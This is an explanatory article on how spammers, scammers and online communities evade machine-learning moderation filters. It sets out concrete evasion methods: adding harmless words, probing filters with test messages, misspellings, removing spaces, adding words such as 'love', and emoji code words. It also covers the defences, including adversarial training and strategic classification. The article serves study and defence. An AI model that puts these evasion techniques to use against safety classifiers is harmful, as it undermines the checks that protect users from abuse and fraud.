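# How adversaries evade AI-based trust and safety systems

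## How do platforms use machine learning to find abuse?

Trust and safety is the work of keeping abuse, fraud and illegal content off an online service. Social networks, video sites and marketplaces all look for violations as different as spam, scams, hate speech, images of child sexual abuse and fake accounts. A decade ago Facebook relied mainly on its users to report abuse. Software now makes most of the decisions, and much of it consists of classifiers, which are models that score how likely an item is to break a rule. Many people whose posts a classifier blocks turn to evasion, which means changing content or behaviour so that the detector misses it but it still serves its purpose.

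Companies automate moderation because users post too much for people to review. Users produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), and the company removed less than 1% of them. Meta puts its safety and security team at around 40,000 people. If all of them did nothing but review posts, and the total were only 200 billion, each person would have to judge five million items in the quarter, or one every 1.6 seconds, day and night. Some critics have come to accept automated moderation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued in 2020 that it had to be temporary, but York and McSherry (2026) titled their essay for the group *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*.

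### One post through the system

Suppose someone posts a picture and a link in a Facebook group, promising guaranteed returns on an investment. Meta describes what happens next in its *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), published under the European Union law that requires large platforms to disclose how they moderate content.

Platforms first apply rate limits, which cap how fast an account can repeat an action such as posting and stop simple bots. They then check content against known abuse. In hash matching, software reduces a file to a compact fingerprint and compares it with a list of fingerprints of known abuse. Meta uses this general approach for web addresses, text, images, audio and video, and it typically removes anything identical or nearly identical to an item on its lists. If reviewers have already caught the same scam picture elsewhere, the post is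 blocked at this step. Matching is very good at finding copies, even millions of them, but someone has to identify the first one.

If nothing matches, classifiers score the post. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) explains that one model predicts whether the content breaks a rule, and a separate system decides whether to delete it, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to a human reviewer. The second system acts when a score passes a set threshold. Meta sets the threshold for automatic removal high because a lower one would take down more posts by people who describe or condemn the hate speech aimed at them, according to Guy Rosen, then its vice president of integrity, in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021). A post with a middling score therefore often stays up but is shown to fewer people.

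Models also assess the account behind a post, using evidence such as profile details and posting patterns. Platforms act against more accounts than posts. In the first half of 2025, Facebook closed 108.7 million accounts in the EU, 97% of them automatically, and removed 23.8 million ordinary posts.

Posts that software cannot settle join a queue for human review. Meta (2024) ranks that queue by severity, by how fast the content is spreading and by how likely it is to break a rule, so a scam post with a small audience may wait behind a spreading threat of violence. (In 2026 the company began to move more of this work to newer AI systems, including large language models.) User reports feed the same process, but software may decide on a reported post alone if it can analyse it. The exception is formal notices that content is illegal under EU law, which Facebook's staff review by hand. The median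 time to action on these notices in early 2025 was 9.2 hours.

The last stage is the appeal. Meta's EU figures for Facebook in the first half of 2025 show that how much of the work software does and how often appeals succeed depend heavily on the kind of abuse.

| Type of violation | Posts removed | Automated share of removals | Restored posts as a share of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 27% |
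| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 55% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 17% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 12% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 16% |
| Fraud and deception | 0.6 million | 54% | 54% |
| All types | 23.8 million | 81% | 35% |

Spam and nudity are often recognisable from the item alone. Whether a sentence is bullying depends on who wrote it to whom, and people still make most bullying removals. The last column is not an error rate, since many people never appeal and a restored post was not always removed by mistake. The pattern is similar across platforms. The European Commission counts 165 million appealed decisions under the law, of which platforms reversed 30%.

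### Where the labels come from

A classifier learns from examples labeled with the right answer, and most of those labels come from the process just described. When Facebook's reviewers remove something, they label it with the policy it broke. Meta uses these labels to train its classifiers and to extend its lists for matching. User reports contribute indirectly by bringing posts to a reviewer's attention.

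This arrangement biases the training data toward abuse that the platform has already found, because a post usually reaches a reviewer after a model flags it or a user reports it. Suppose the investment scam gets a middling score and a reviewer removes it. Its picture can then go on the matching list, its wording becomes a training example, and the next copy will probably be removed within seconds. Now suppose that a different scam uses a pitch absent from the training data, in a closed group whose members believe it. The post gets a low score and nobody reports it, so no reviewer sees it and it is never labeled as a scam.

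Two things reduce the bias. First, classifiers generalise to some extent. As Meta points out, they can catch some previously unseen violations, which matching cannot do. How well this works depends on how closely the new abuse resembles the old. Second, platforms check some material outside the loop. Meta audits random samples of the decisions its algorithms and reviewers make. Before it launches a new tool, it also runs the tool in a logging mode, which records what the tool would have done, and people check the results against current content.

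### Why rare abuse is hard to filter

Take a platform that receives 1,000,000 posts, of which 1,000 break a rule. Prevalence, the share of content that breaks a rule, is 0.1%. A classifier catches 900 of the 1,000. Its recall, the share of all violating items that the system catches, is therefore 90%. It also flags 1% of the permitted posts, which sounds like a small error. But there are 999,000 permitted posts, so 1% of them makes 9,990 false positives, permitted items that the system wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that really break the rule:

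900 / (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8%

Eleven of every twelve flags are wrong, even though the classifier catches most violating posts and mistakenly flags only a small share of permitted ones. Permitted posts outnumber violating ones by 999 to 1, so that small share still contains many more posts than the classifier correctly flags.

The platform can raise the threshold. If the stricter setting flags only 0.01% of permitted posts, about 100, and catches 500 violations, precision rises to 500 / 600, or about 83%, but half the abuse now gets through. No setting of this classifier gives both high precision and high recall, which would require a better classifier or more information about each post.

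A platform can use both settings at once. The loose one is useless for automatic removal but good for filling a review queue, because reviewers find a violation in one of every twelve posts it flags, instead of one in every thousand posts. The strict one can remove posts without human review. Someone posting a scam therefore only has to bring its score below the strict threshold to avoid automatic removal, even if it still looks suspicious enough to be sent to the review queue. If the queue is long, the scam may stay up for some time before a reviewer sees it.

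Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, can be high even when a filter misses much of the abuse. The strict setting makes about 600 mistakes in a million decisions, which is 99.94% accuracy, but a filter that never flagged anything would score 99.9%. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures that eight platforms reported to the EU for the second half of 2025, and some of them show the same pattern. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00, a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52, which is close to the strict setting above. YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.99 for user content but a recall of 0.0015. X and TikTok reported much higher recall, at 0.99 and 0.94.

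To compute recall, a company must estimate how many violations it missed by looking for them in content it took no action on. The spread from 0.0015 to 0.99 more likely reflects different ways of counting than differences in skill, so these numbers are a poor basis for ranking the companies.

Precision is easier to measure, and therefore to manage, because a company only has to re-check a sample of what it removed. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of worldwide removals at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. According to Ars Technica's *Facebook AI moderator confused videos of mass shootings and car washes* (2021), which drew on leaked documents and Wall Street Journal reporting, company insiders said engineers had become more likely to train models that avoid false positives but let more hate speech through.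 Facebook's surveys had found that users around the world worried least about wrongful removals.

### Proactive rate and prevalence

Platforms like to publish their proactive rate, the share of removed content that they found before any user reported it. These rates are usually high. TikTok's was 99.1% worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. Meta says that of the 159 million scam ads it removed in 2025, it took down 92% before anyone reported them.

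This calculation leaves out abuse that nobody found. The strict classifier in the earlier example removes 500 of the 1,000 violating posts. If user reports lead to the removal of 15 more, the proactive rate is 500 / 515, or 97%, even though 485 violating posts remain online. If the platform makes its reporting form harder to find, so that reports lead to only 5 removals, the proactive rate rises to 99% and the number of violating posts left online rises to 495.

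Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech, the share of removed posts that it found before users reported them, rose from 23.6% when first published to over 97% in 2021. In March 2021, Ars Technica reports, an internal team estimated that automated removals accounted for only 3–5% of views of hate speech. The figures are compatible because the proactive rate covers only removed posts, while the team's estimate covers views of all hate speech, found or not. Facebook objected that the estimate ignored demotion, which is fair, since a post that few people see does less harm. But Facebook's Rosen conceded that "our proactive rate doesn't tell us what we are missing". The company had also added hurdles to user reporting in 2019, which, according to Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, inflated the technology's apparent success.

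Rosen preferred to measure prevalence, which counts views of violating content instead of posts. Meta's *Prevalence* (2025) explains that staff draw a sample of content views, people label each sampled post as violating or not, and the violating share of the sample estimates prevalence across the service. The sample includes posts that no model flagged and no user reported, so it can reveal abuse that the pipeline missed. For the second quarter of 2026, Meta estimated that 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook were of adult nudity or sexual activity, down from 0.10–0.11% two quarters earlier, and credited large language models with closing gaps in enforcement. Over the same period, the share of views that were of violent and graphic content rose to 0.20–0.21%, which the company attributed to world events.

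Rarity also makes prevalence hard to measure. At a prevalence of 0.07%, 10,000 randomly chosen views contain about seven violations, and for rarer abuse such as terrorist propaganda, Meta can often give only an upper limit. For some types of abuse, Meta therefore samples more heavily where violations are more likely. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues at Pinterest use machine learning to help choose the sample and a language model to label it (*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, 2026). Meta's estimates also exclude private conversations on Messenger and Instagram, where much fraud and grooming could go unseen.

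The labelling is the weak point for studying evasion. Meta's measured prevalence of nudity, graphic violence and (on Facebook) bullying rose in the third quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed largely to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. If better training can raise the figure, labellers had probably been missing violations before. A scam or slur disguised well enough to fool the labeller is counted as permitted content, which lowers the measured prevalence. Meta announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it would start using AI for this measurement as well. If the models that label the sample share blind spots with the models that filter posts, the same disguise could defeat both.

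## Why does a filter trained on past abuse miss new abuse?

Machine learning is much better at finding things similar to what it has seen than at finding something new, as Sommer and Paxson argued about detecting computer break-ins in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). A filter trained on thousands of pharmacy adverts will probably recognise the next one, even if the seller has reworded it. It is more likely to miss the first fake parcel notice, because little in its training data resembles one.

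Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it now processes. Some shift happens without anyone trying to fool the filter, such as when slang changes, an election fills posts with new names, or the platform opens in another country. Other shift happens because people react to the filter. A spammer whose messages stop arriving is often an adaptive adversary, someone who sees what the system blocked and adjusts the next attempt.

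The two kinds of shift need different repairs. A platform can deal with new slang by retraining on recent posts, and people don't invent more slang in response. But each repair against an adaptive adversary gives that adversary a reason to change again. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) that the standard methods for data that drift over time don't cover this case, because they don't allow the drift to depend on the classifier.

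Their spam experiments suggest that deliberate changes can hurt a filter much more than a shift in topic. Filters trained on mail from a linguistics mailing list were tested on a second collection, whose legitimate mail was about conferences and jobs. They did only marginally worse than filters trained on that second collection, though the two topics may be fairly close, and a bigger shift could have hurt performance more. But when a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, an ordinary filter went from missing 94 of 481 spam messages to missing all 481.

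### Evasion as a game with costs

A simple filter shows how added words can do this. Many spam filters of that period were linear: they gave each word a weight, added up the weights and blocked a message if the total exceeded a threshold. In a naive Bayes filter, then the most popular kind, the weight depends on how often the word appears in each type of mail:

weight = ln (frequency in spam / frequency in legitimate mail)

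A weight of 2.0 means the word is about seven times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, and a weight of −0.5 means it is about 1.6 times as common in legitimate mail.

Suppose a scam message contains three suspicious words with weights of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0. They total 4.5, the threshold is 3, and the filter blocks the message. The scammer then adds four harmless words with a weight of −0.5 each:

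2.0 + 1.5 + 1.0 − (4 × 0.5) = 2.5

The message passes, and the victim reads the same pitch as before. The weights were accurate when the filter was trained, because those four words were more common in legitimate mail when scammers had no reason to use them.

Dalvi and colleagues treat this as a game between the spammer and the filter's owner. The spammer gains something from every message that gets through and loses something with every change. For each blocked message, the spammer looks for the changes that bring the score below the threshold with the smallest loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than delivery is worth. If delivery is worth 20 units and each added word takes away 1, the four words above leave a net gain of 16. If the only way through were to delete the link to the shop, the spammer would give up on the message, since it would no longer sell anything. For the filter's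 owner, blocking a legitimate email does far more damage than letting one spam message through, and some signals cost money to collect.

The filter's owner can plan for the spammer's response. When a message looks legitimate, the filter identifies which spam messages a spammer could have turned into this one and adds their probability to the chance that the message is spam. A message that scores 2.5 and contains four of the most useful harmless words becomes suspicious, because a spam message that originally scored 4.5 could look the same once disguised with those words. The table gives the number of spam messages missed, out of 481, in the linguistics collection.

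| What the spammer does | Ordinary filter | Filter that anticipates changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | |
| Adds words, at a fixed cost per word | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words, at a cost per letter | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The filter recovers almost fully when the spammer can only add words, and partly when the spammer can reword the pitch. But the test favored the filter, which had information about the changes the spammer could make and the effort each one took, while the spammer assumed that the filter would not adapt.

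### How much a spammer needs to know

The game also assumes that the spammer has full knowledge of the original filter, which real spammers rarely have. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, called this assumption unrealistic and measured how well spammers could do with less knowledge. They trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by volunteers. One was a naive Bayes filter, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up weights but sets them to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. They then counted how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through.

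In Lowd and Meek's tests without feedback from the filter, adding random dictionary words made spam easier to catch. Many spammers had already padded their messages this way, so random words had become a sign of spam. Adding common English words helped the spammer, but it took between 845 and 2,110 of them. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) cites this work as showing that adding random or common words is ineffective. That is a fair reading of those two tests, but with a better-chosen list, the spammer needed only 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy, still without feedback.

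Spammers who could send test messages and see which ones arrived did far better. With 3,000 to 4,300 tests, they needed 59 words against a naive Bayes filter and 20 against a maximum entropy filter. With 60,000 to 70,000 tests, those numbers fell to 29 and 9.

The maximum entropy filter did better by the usual measure, missing 31% less spam at the same rate of false positives, but it was easier to beat for a spammer who could run tests. It put large weights on some words, which helped it sort past mail but also gave the spammer a few very effective words to find. A platform that picks its model by accuracy on last month's data could therefore pick the one that is easier to evade.

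In a companion paper, *Adversarial Learning* (2005), the same researchers asked how many tests a spammer needs in principle. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and wants to get the blocked message through with as little change as possible. The spammer doesn't need to reconstruct the whole filter to do this. For a linear filter with continuous features, the researchers proved that a spammer can get as close as desired to the smallest change that works, using a number of tests that grows only moderately (polynomially) with the size of the problem. If the features are yes-or-no facts, such as whether a word is present, even determining whether a given word can ever matter may be computationally intractable. But when all changes count equally, the spammer can still find an evasion that uses at most twice the minimum number of changes.

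The median number of tests on the Hotmail filters ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list of words. The method typically made at most 17% more changes to the email than the minimum needed, and never more than 50% more. It failed in 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy, where the simulated spammer never found a starting point because it could change only the words in the body of the email.

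Later classifiers don't simply add up word weights, so these word counts don't apply to them, but learning from a system's answers still seems to work. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview that draws on Google's experience, reports that outsiders can approximate most types of model this way, including deep neural networks.

### Planning for people who will game the system

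People who are not spammers also adjust to classifiers. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from a finding that children do better at school if their parents own many books. If a school used this fact to choose pupils, some parents would soon buy books they never read to get their children admitted. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it.

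"Strategic Classification" models the problem as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a classifier, and the Contestant may then change their features, at a cost, before being classified. Acceptance is worth +1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, so a Contestant who would be rejected will change their features to gain acceptance if the cost is below 2. The Jury aims to classify the Contestant correctly based on their original features.

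For some kinds of cost, the Jury's best strategy is to set a higher threshold. Say a school wants children from homes with at least 50 books, and parents will buy at most 30 books to get a place. The school should then require 80. A family with 50 books buys 30 and gets in, while a family with 49 would need 31 and so buys none. The school admits the children it wanted, even though everyone knows the rule.

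But the family with 50 books has had to buy 30 more to get a place the school meant it to have anyway. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) studies this burden and warns that it can make classification more unfair, because it falls more heavily on some groups than others. On a marketplace, an honest new seller might similarly have to supply extra documents because scammers also open new shops.

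Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that a spammer loses money by removing a link or phone number but can freely change the length of a review. Their classifier beat a standard one even when spammers made only small changes and the assumed costs were partly wrong. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) reran the experiment and found that a standard model's accuracy fell from 81% to about 54% once spammers could react, when guessing would have scored 50%. A model that correctly accounted for their reactions could reach about 80%.

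Estimating the cost of each change correctly is hard, because a platform has to guess it for people it has never met. Hardt and colleagues' efficient method also needs costs with a particular structure. Roughly, each state is assigned a number, and the cost of moving between two states is the difference between their numbers. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls this assumption strong and somewhat unrealistic. Hardt and colleagues proved that without some such structure, even getting close to the best classifier is computationally intractable in the worst case. They also doubt that a platform can avoid the problem by keeping its classifier secret, because details leak and outsiders can learn a lot from its decisions.

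### Can retraining catch up?

Most platforms retrain their filters, which works well for a single round. The attacks that used test messages cut the amount of spam that Lowd and Meek's filters blocked by 63% to 99.9%. The researchers then disguised the spam in another set of 5,000 messages, labelled it correctly and added it to the training data, a method now known as adversarial training. The retrained filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack, even when it was disguised. However, the simulated spammers used the same word lists in the second test, whereas real spammers would look for new words.

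Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a theory of what happens over many rounds. They call a prediction performative if it changes what it predicts, as when a traffic forecast sends drivers onto another road. Write D(θ) for the data that appear once a company uses model θ. Retraining then picks the model that would have made the smallest average error on the data the last model produced:

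θ(next) = the θ with the lowest expected loss on D(θ(current))

A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model. Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on the product ε × β/γ. ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, while β and γ describe the shape of the loss function, the formula that measures the model's errors. If the product is below 1, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most that product. If it is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of the original. If the product is 1 or more, retraining may never reach a stable model.

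Dalvi and colleagues simulated a simplified, repeated version of their spam game and found that the contest between spammers and the filter did not settle. Spammers added the words that looked most legitimate. After the filter was retrained on that spam, the words no longer helped, so spammers dropped them. Once the words had disappeared from spam, they looked legitimate again and spammers went back to using them. The filter's performance alternated between two levels for as long as the simulation ran.

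Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once the product is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding an equilibrium in games in general. Researchers widely believe that no fast method exists for that problem. If they are right, no procedure, even one more sophisticated than plain retraining, can break the cycle efficiently in every case. The result concerns the worst case, so a particular spam filter may be easier to stabilise.

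A filter could be stable and still let plenty of spam through, if spammers and the platform settle into a pattern that retraining doesn't change. Perdomo and colleagues show that a stable model is close to the best one under conditions similar to those for convergence, including limits on how strongly people react. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains that this theory leaves out people's aims and assumes instead that they react smoothly. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. A scammer who moves the pitch from text into a picture violates both assumptions, because the change is abrupt and the data changes while the filter stays the same. The theory therefore fits people who adjust within a known set of options better than people who invent new ones.

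### Why fast, cheap protection can be brittle

Automated filters protect a huge service quickly and at little cost per post, but some of the choices that make this possible also make evasion easier.

Filters need little computing power partly because they rely on features that software can read directly from a post, such as its words, length and formatting. A spammer can usually change these just as easily. Ordinary training gives weight to whatever features separated spam from other posts in the past, regardless of how hard they are to change. In the spam reviews, for example, a spammer could use fewer capital letters with no downside, but would lose the sale by removing the phone number.

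Instant blocking keeps people from seeing a post, but the adversary also learns right away that this version failed. In Lowd and Meek's tests of getting spam past filters, such feedback cut the number of words needed from 149 to 9 against one filter and from 112 to 29 against the other. Adding random errors to the filter's answers would not help much, because a spammer can repeat each test and average the results. Hiding the answers would solve only part of the problem, because a well-chosen list of words got half of the blocked spam through without any feedback.

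Whether this testing is worthwhile depends on how much spam the attacker can then send. Lowd and Meek note that sending 100,000 test messages is reasonable if it gets 10 million emails past a filter. If the filter guards only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 tests may be too many. Attackers therefore have a lot to gain from beating a model that a platform uses for everyone. The platform can reduce the risk by combining different methods. Gmail, according to Bursztein, uses a linear classifier, a deep-learning classifier and a reputation system, among other techniques, so a spammer has to get past all of them at once.

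Higher thresholds protect people from wrongful removal but let more abuse through. If the scam filter's threshold were 4 instead of 3, two harmless words would be enough to evade it, because they bring the total to 3.5. When Dalvi and colleagues raised the penalty for blocking a legitimate email from 10 times to 1,000 times the penalty for missing a spam email, their filter missed 165 of the 481 spam messages instead of 94, even with no attack, and blocked one legitimate email instead of two. Lowd and Meek also found their filters easier to evade when they allowed 5% of legitimate email to be wrongly blocked instead of 10%.

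Finally, abuse that nobody notices never becomes a training example. Suppose scammers make 10,000 posts a day and a new disguise gets 8,000 of them through. If users report 1% of those, reviewers label 80 disguised posts a day. The filter catches the other 2,000 posts, which it could already recognise, and these also become training examples. The new training data then contain 25 familiar posts for every disguised one. Engineers can give the disguised posts extra weight, as Lowd and Meek did in their retraining test, but only after someone has found them. Adversaries also supply false labels. Bursztein reports that spammers made at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 to shift Gmail's filter by reporting masses of spam as legitimate.

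### The response lag

If a filter can always miss something new, much depends on how long the new abuse keeps working. *The Adversarial Cycle of Computer Attacks and Defenses* summarises a four-phase model that Stein, Chen and Mangla developed at Facebook. In the attack phase, nobody has noticed the abuse. In the detect phase, the platform knows about it but is still preparing a response. In the defence phase, the attack no longer works. In the mutate phase, the adversary has realised this and is looking for a way around the defence. The adversary controls the first two phases and the platform controls the last two. The response lag, which is the time from a new evasion appearing to the fix taking effect, covers the attack and detect phases.

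Suppose adversaries make 10,000 abusive posts a day and a filter catches 95% of them, so 500 get through. If a new evasion cuts detection to 20%, 8,000 get through, which is 7,500 more a day. An extra 105,000 posts get through if the platform takes 14 days to restore detection to 95%, and 15,000 if it takes two days.

Now suppose the adversary switches to a new evasion every 10 days, and each fix works only against the evasion it was built for. A platform that needs 14 days to build a fix always finishes four days after the adversary has moved on, so its detection rate stays at 20% even if its engineers do excellent work. A platform that needs two days has a detection rate of 20% for two days out of every ten and 95% for the other eight, an average of 80%.

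The adversary could respond by switching to a new evasion every two days, which would bring the faster platform down to 20% as well. But inventing evasions takes work. If a new one costs as much as the adversary earns from 50,000 posts, it makes money against the 14-day fix, which allows 105,000 extra posts, but loses money against the two-day fix, which allows 15,000. A platform can therefore make an evasion unprofitable by fixing it quickly, even if it can't prevent it.

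The best argument for fast, large-scale automation is that a platform can protect every user with one update to its model, even though sharing a model also exposes every user to the same evasion. A large service can also notice patterns that would be invisible in a few accounts. According to Bursztein, people began abusing Google's cloud computers to mine cryptocurrency when the price of bitcoin soared in 2017. Google had not anticipated this, but mining uses a computer so differently from normal work that software looking for unusual behaviour detected it, and the company was able to curb the abuse.

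Mining was relatively easy to detect because it is only profitable with heavy computing, which miners could not easily hide. A scam post that reads like an ordinary post leaves no such trace. Speed and scale help the platform when new evasions are hard to invent, when they show up quickly in complaints or unusual activity, and when a fix for one also stops similar ones. They mostly help the adversary when testing is easy, small changes are enough to evade the filter, and victims don't realise they should complain.

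Some attacks also end before a filter can be retrained. In a keynote, Stein (2011) listed the importance of speed as one way that fighting abuse differs from ordinary machine learning. The keynote plotted a phishing attack, in thousands of messages an hour, that lasted roughly 20 hours, so even the two-day fix would have come too late.

Faster retraining shortens only part of the lag. If users take 12 days to report a new scam and retraining takes two, a company that halves its retraining time still needs 13 days to respond. Finding out sooner what the filter misses would save far more time.

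## How do people get forbidden text past a filter?

A text filter works from the wording of a post, so the easiest way past it is usually to change the wording. People misspell the word they expect the filter to catch, replace it with an emoji or an agreed code word, or add harmless text around it.

### Misspelled hashtags on Instagram

In 2012 Instagram began restricting hashtags that people used to promote eating disorders. It stopped showing search results for some and put a warning in front of others. Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) studied the aftermath in *#thyghgapp*, using 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. They could not search for the banned tags, so they collected posts for 30 days from nine related tags that still worked and looked at which other hashtags appeared in those posts.

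Georgia Tech's press release *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) describes a study that found 17 popular tags that Instagram had restricted. Users responded by misspelling the tags, typically by doubling, dropping or swapping a letter or two. A pattern search and manual check found 672 variants, about 40 for each restricted tag. Participation and support were 15–30% higher among people who used the variants. They also posted about self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than the wider community did.

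The comparison doesn't establish the release's conclusion that the ban made things worse, though it may have. Someone who looks for an unrestricted spelling is probably more committed than someone who types the ordinary word, and would probably post more extreme material with or without a ban. The study is better evidence that blocking 17 words did not stop these users from finding one another.

A follow-up on the same hashtags, *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017), found that 51% of the posts it studied used at least one variant and none of the original tags. Misspellings became more common over time and moved further from the original word. Newcomers drove the change by adopting the most distorted spellings, and posts with more distorted tags received more likes. The odd spellings seem to have served partly to show membership in the group, which gave users a reason to keep using them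 whether or not Instagram still blocked the original tags.

Instagram could have blocked all 672 variants too. The researchers found them with simple patterns, but needed people to sort the results, because a pattern loose enough to catch every misspelling also catches unrelated words. By the time the sorting is done, users may have moved on to other spellings. Chancellor suggested leaving the tags searchable and showing anyone who selects one links to support organisations, or adding recovery-related terms to the search suggestions. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) documents a case where TikTok both blocked a tag and sent users to mental health resources.

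The TikTok research also shows why a longer blocklist can hurt people who want to talk about recovery. *Hidden in Plain Sight* counted how often ten filter-evading hashtags appeared with mainstream ones. More than half of their 636 uses were alongside the tag for recovery, though that share is inflated because the researchers included recovery tags in their search terms. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024), which used GPT-4 to summarise the descriptions of videos with evading tags, also found that most of those tags led mainly to material about recovery and mental health awareness. A video may not match its description, but many people who misspell these words appear to be trying to talk about getting better, and they use the same misspellings as people who encourage the illness.

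### Code words in anti-vaccine groups

During the pandemic, Facebook removed posts and groups that spread false claims about Covid-19 vaccines, and some groups changed their names in response. Audacy's *Anti-vax Facebook groups change names to 'Dance Party' to avoid deletion*, which relays reporting by NBC News, describes one with more than 40,000 members that had disguised itself as a dance event. Most such groups were private and did not appear in search results, and this one had stopped accepting requests to join. These measures made the group harder to find, both for Facebook's reviewers and for people it might have wanted to persuade.

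Others replaced forbidden words with code words. In 2022 the BBC's *Anti-vax groups use carrot emojis to hide Facebook posts* reported on several groups that used a carrot emoji in place of the word "vaccine". The largest had more than 250,000 members and a rule to "use code words for everything". Meta removed the groups after the BBC reported them, but they later reappeared in the BBC's searches. Hannah Rose Kirk, a researcher who helped build a set of tests for emoji-based abuse, said the swap might work because language models of the time had learned from books, articles and websites, which contain few emoji.

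Facebook's response suggests that the groups broke its rules and that the company had not acted until someone pointed them out. It doesn't prove that the carrot was the reason, because Facebook was also slow to act on groups with plain names. The campaign group Media Matters listed hundreds of anti-vaccine groups in 2021 and found most of them still active a week later. Facebook had briefly taken down one group with over 21,000 members. That group's backup soon had more than 11,000, and a moderator there was reminding people to use code words.

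Users could sometimes check whether a disguise worked by using a crude version of the spammers' test messages. *People are using coded language to avoid social media moderation* (Steinberg, 2021) reports on an Instagram user who misspelled "vaccines" in one post and wrote in the caption that this was a test of whether the platform would attach its usual Covid-19 information label. Eight days later, the post still had no label.

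The platforms also had some success. Facebook caught a post that misspelled the brand name of Pfizer's vaccine and attached a fact-check. When Steinberg mentioned a spelling of "Covid" with a zero to Twitter, the company said it was working to add it to its detection systems. This illustrates the response lag, since a journalist had to find the disguise before Twitter began to fix it. A Facebook spokesperson argued that coded language was a sign of enforcement working, because people only look for ways around rules that affect them. Coded language does suggest that the rules force people to make an effort, but people would also use it if everyone had learned to evade the filter.

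It is unclear how much the codes helped anti-vaccine claims spread. *Folk Theories of Avoiding Content Moderation* (Moran, Grasso and Koltai, 2022) describes vaccine opponents on Instagram using several tactics at once, including disguising keywords and posting in stories, which disappear after a day. This makes the effect of any one tactic hard to isolate. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that vaccine-sceptical accounts on Twitter produced a growing share of tweets about vaccines despite sustained removals. However, the study measured the effect of removing content and accounts, and coded language is only one of several things that could have weakened that effect.

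### Algospeak

People who break no rules use the same methods. Algospeak is the use of substitute words and spellings meant to keep automated moderation from recognising a subject. Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023) interviewed TikTok creators about it and collected 70 examples. Sex educators, for instance, misspell or avoid words because they expect the platform to restrict their videos.

Creators rarely know what the filter blocks. They infer it from a removed video or a sudden fall in views, and copy what others do. Some of the words they avoid may never have triggered the filter, and they can keep using a substitute out of habit long after the platform starts detecting it. The spread of a code word is therefore poor evidence that it evades a filter.

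The spread of algospeak also makes unusual spellings weaker evidence of abuse. A spelling that only scammers used would be a useful warning sign, just as random dictionary words became a sign of spam in Lowd and Meek's experiments. Once teachers, patients and comedians use it too, a filter that blocks it will block many harmless posts.

### Laboratory attacks on older filters

Observing communities shows what people try, but seldom how the filter would have handled the undisguised post. Researchers can run both versions through a filter and compare the results. Between 2017 and 2022, they tested many abusive-language filters this way, most of them models much smaller than the language models of 2026.

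One early target was Perspective, a Google service that gives a comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) added typos, punctuation or spaces to abusive sentences by hand. Nine of the disguised sentences scored 0.14 on average, although a person could still easily recognise the insults.

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues retested the nine sentences in *All You Need is "Love"* (2018). The undisguised sentences had an average toxicity score of 0.94. The disguised versions from 2017 now averaged 0.72, so Google had evidently updated the model. But when the researchers removed the spaces between words and added the word "love", the average fell to 0.34, and all nine sentences scored below 0.40, the level below which Google considered a comment unlikely to be toxic. Nine hand-picked sentences are weak evidence of how often such tricks work in general, but they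 do show that the model was still vulnerable to a new disguise after an update that countered an earlier one.

The same team ran a larger test on seven hate-speech models from earlier research. They automatically altered hateful comments in six ways: swapping letters inside words, replacing letters with digits, inserting spaces, removing spaces, and adding 10 to 50 harmless words from either of two lists. The table gives results for two of the models as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the model caught none of the hate speech.

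| Change to the comment | Model that uses characters | Model that uses words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Letters swapped | 0.60 | 0.40 |
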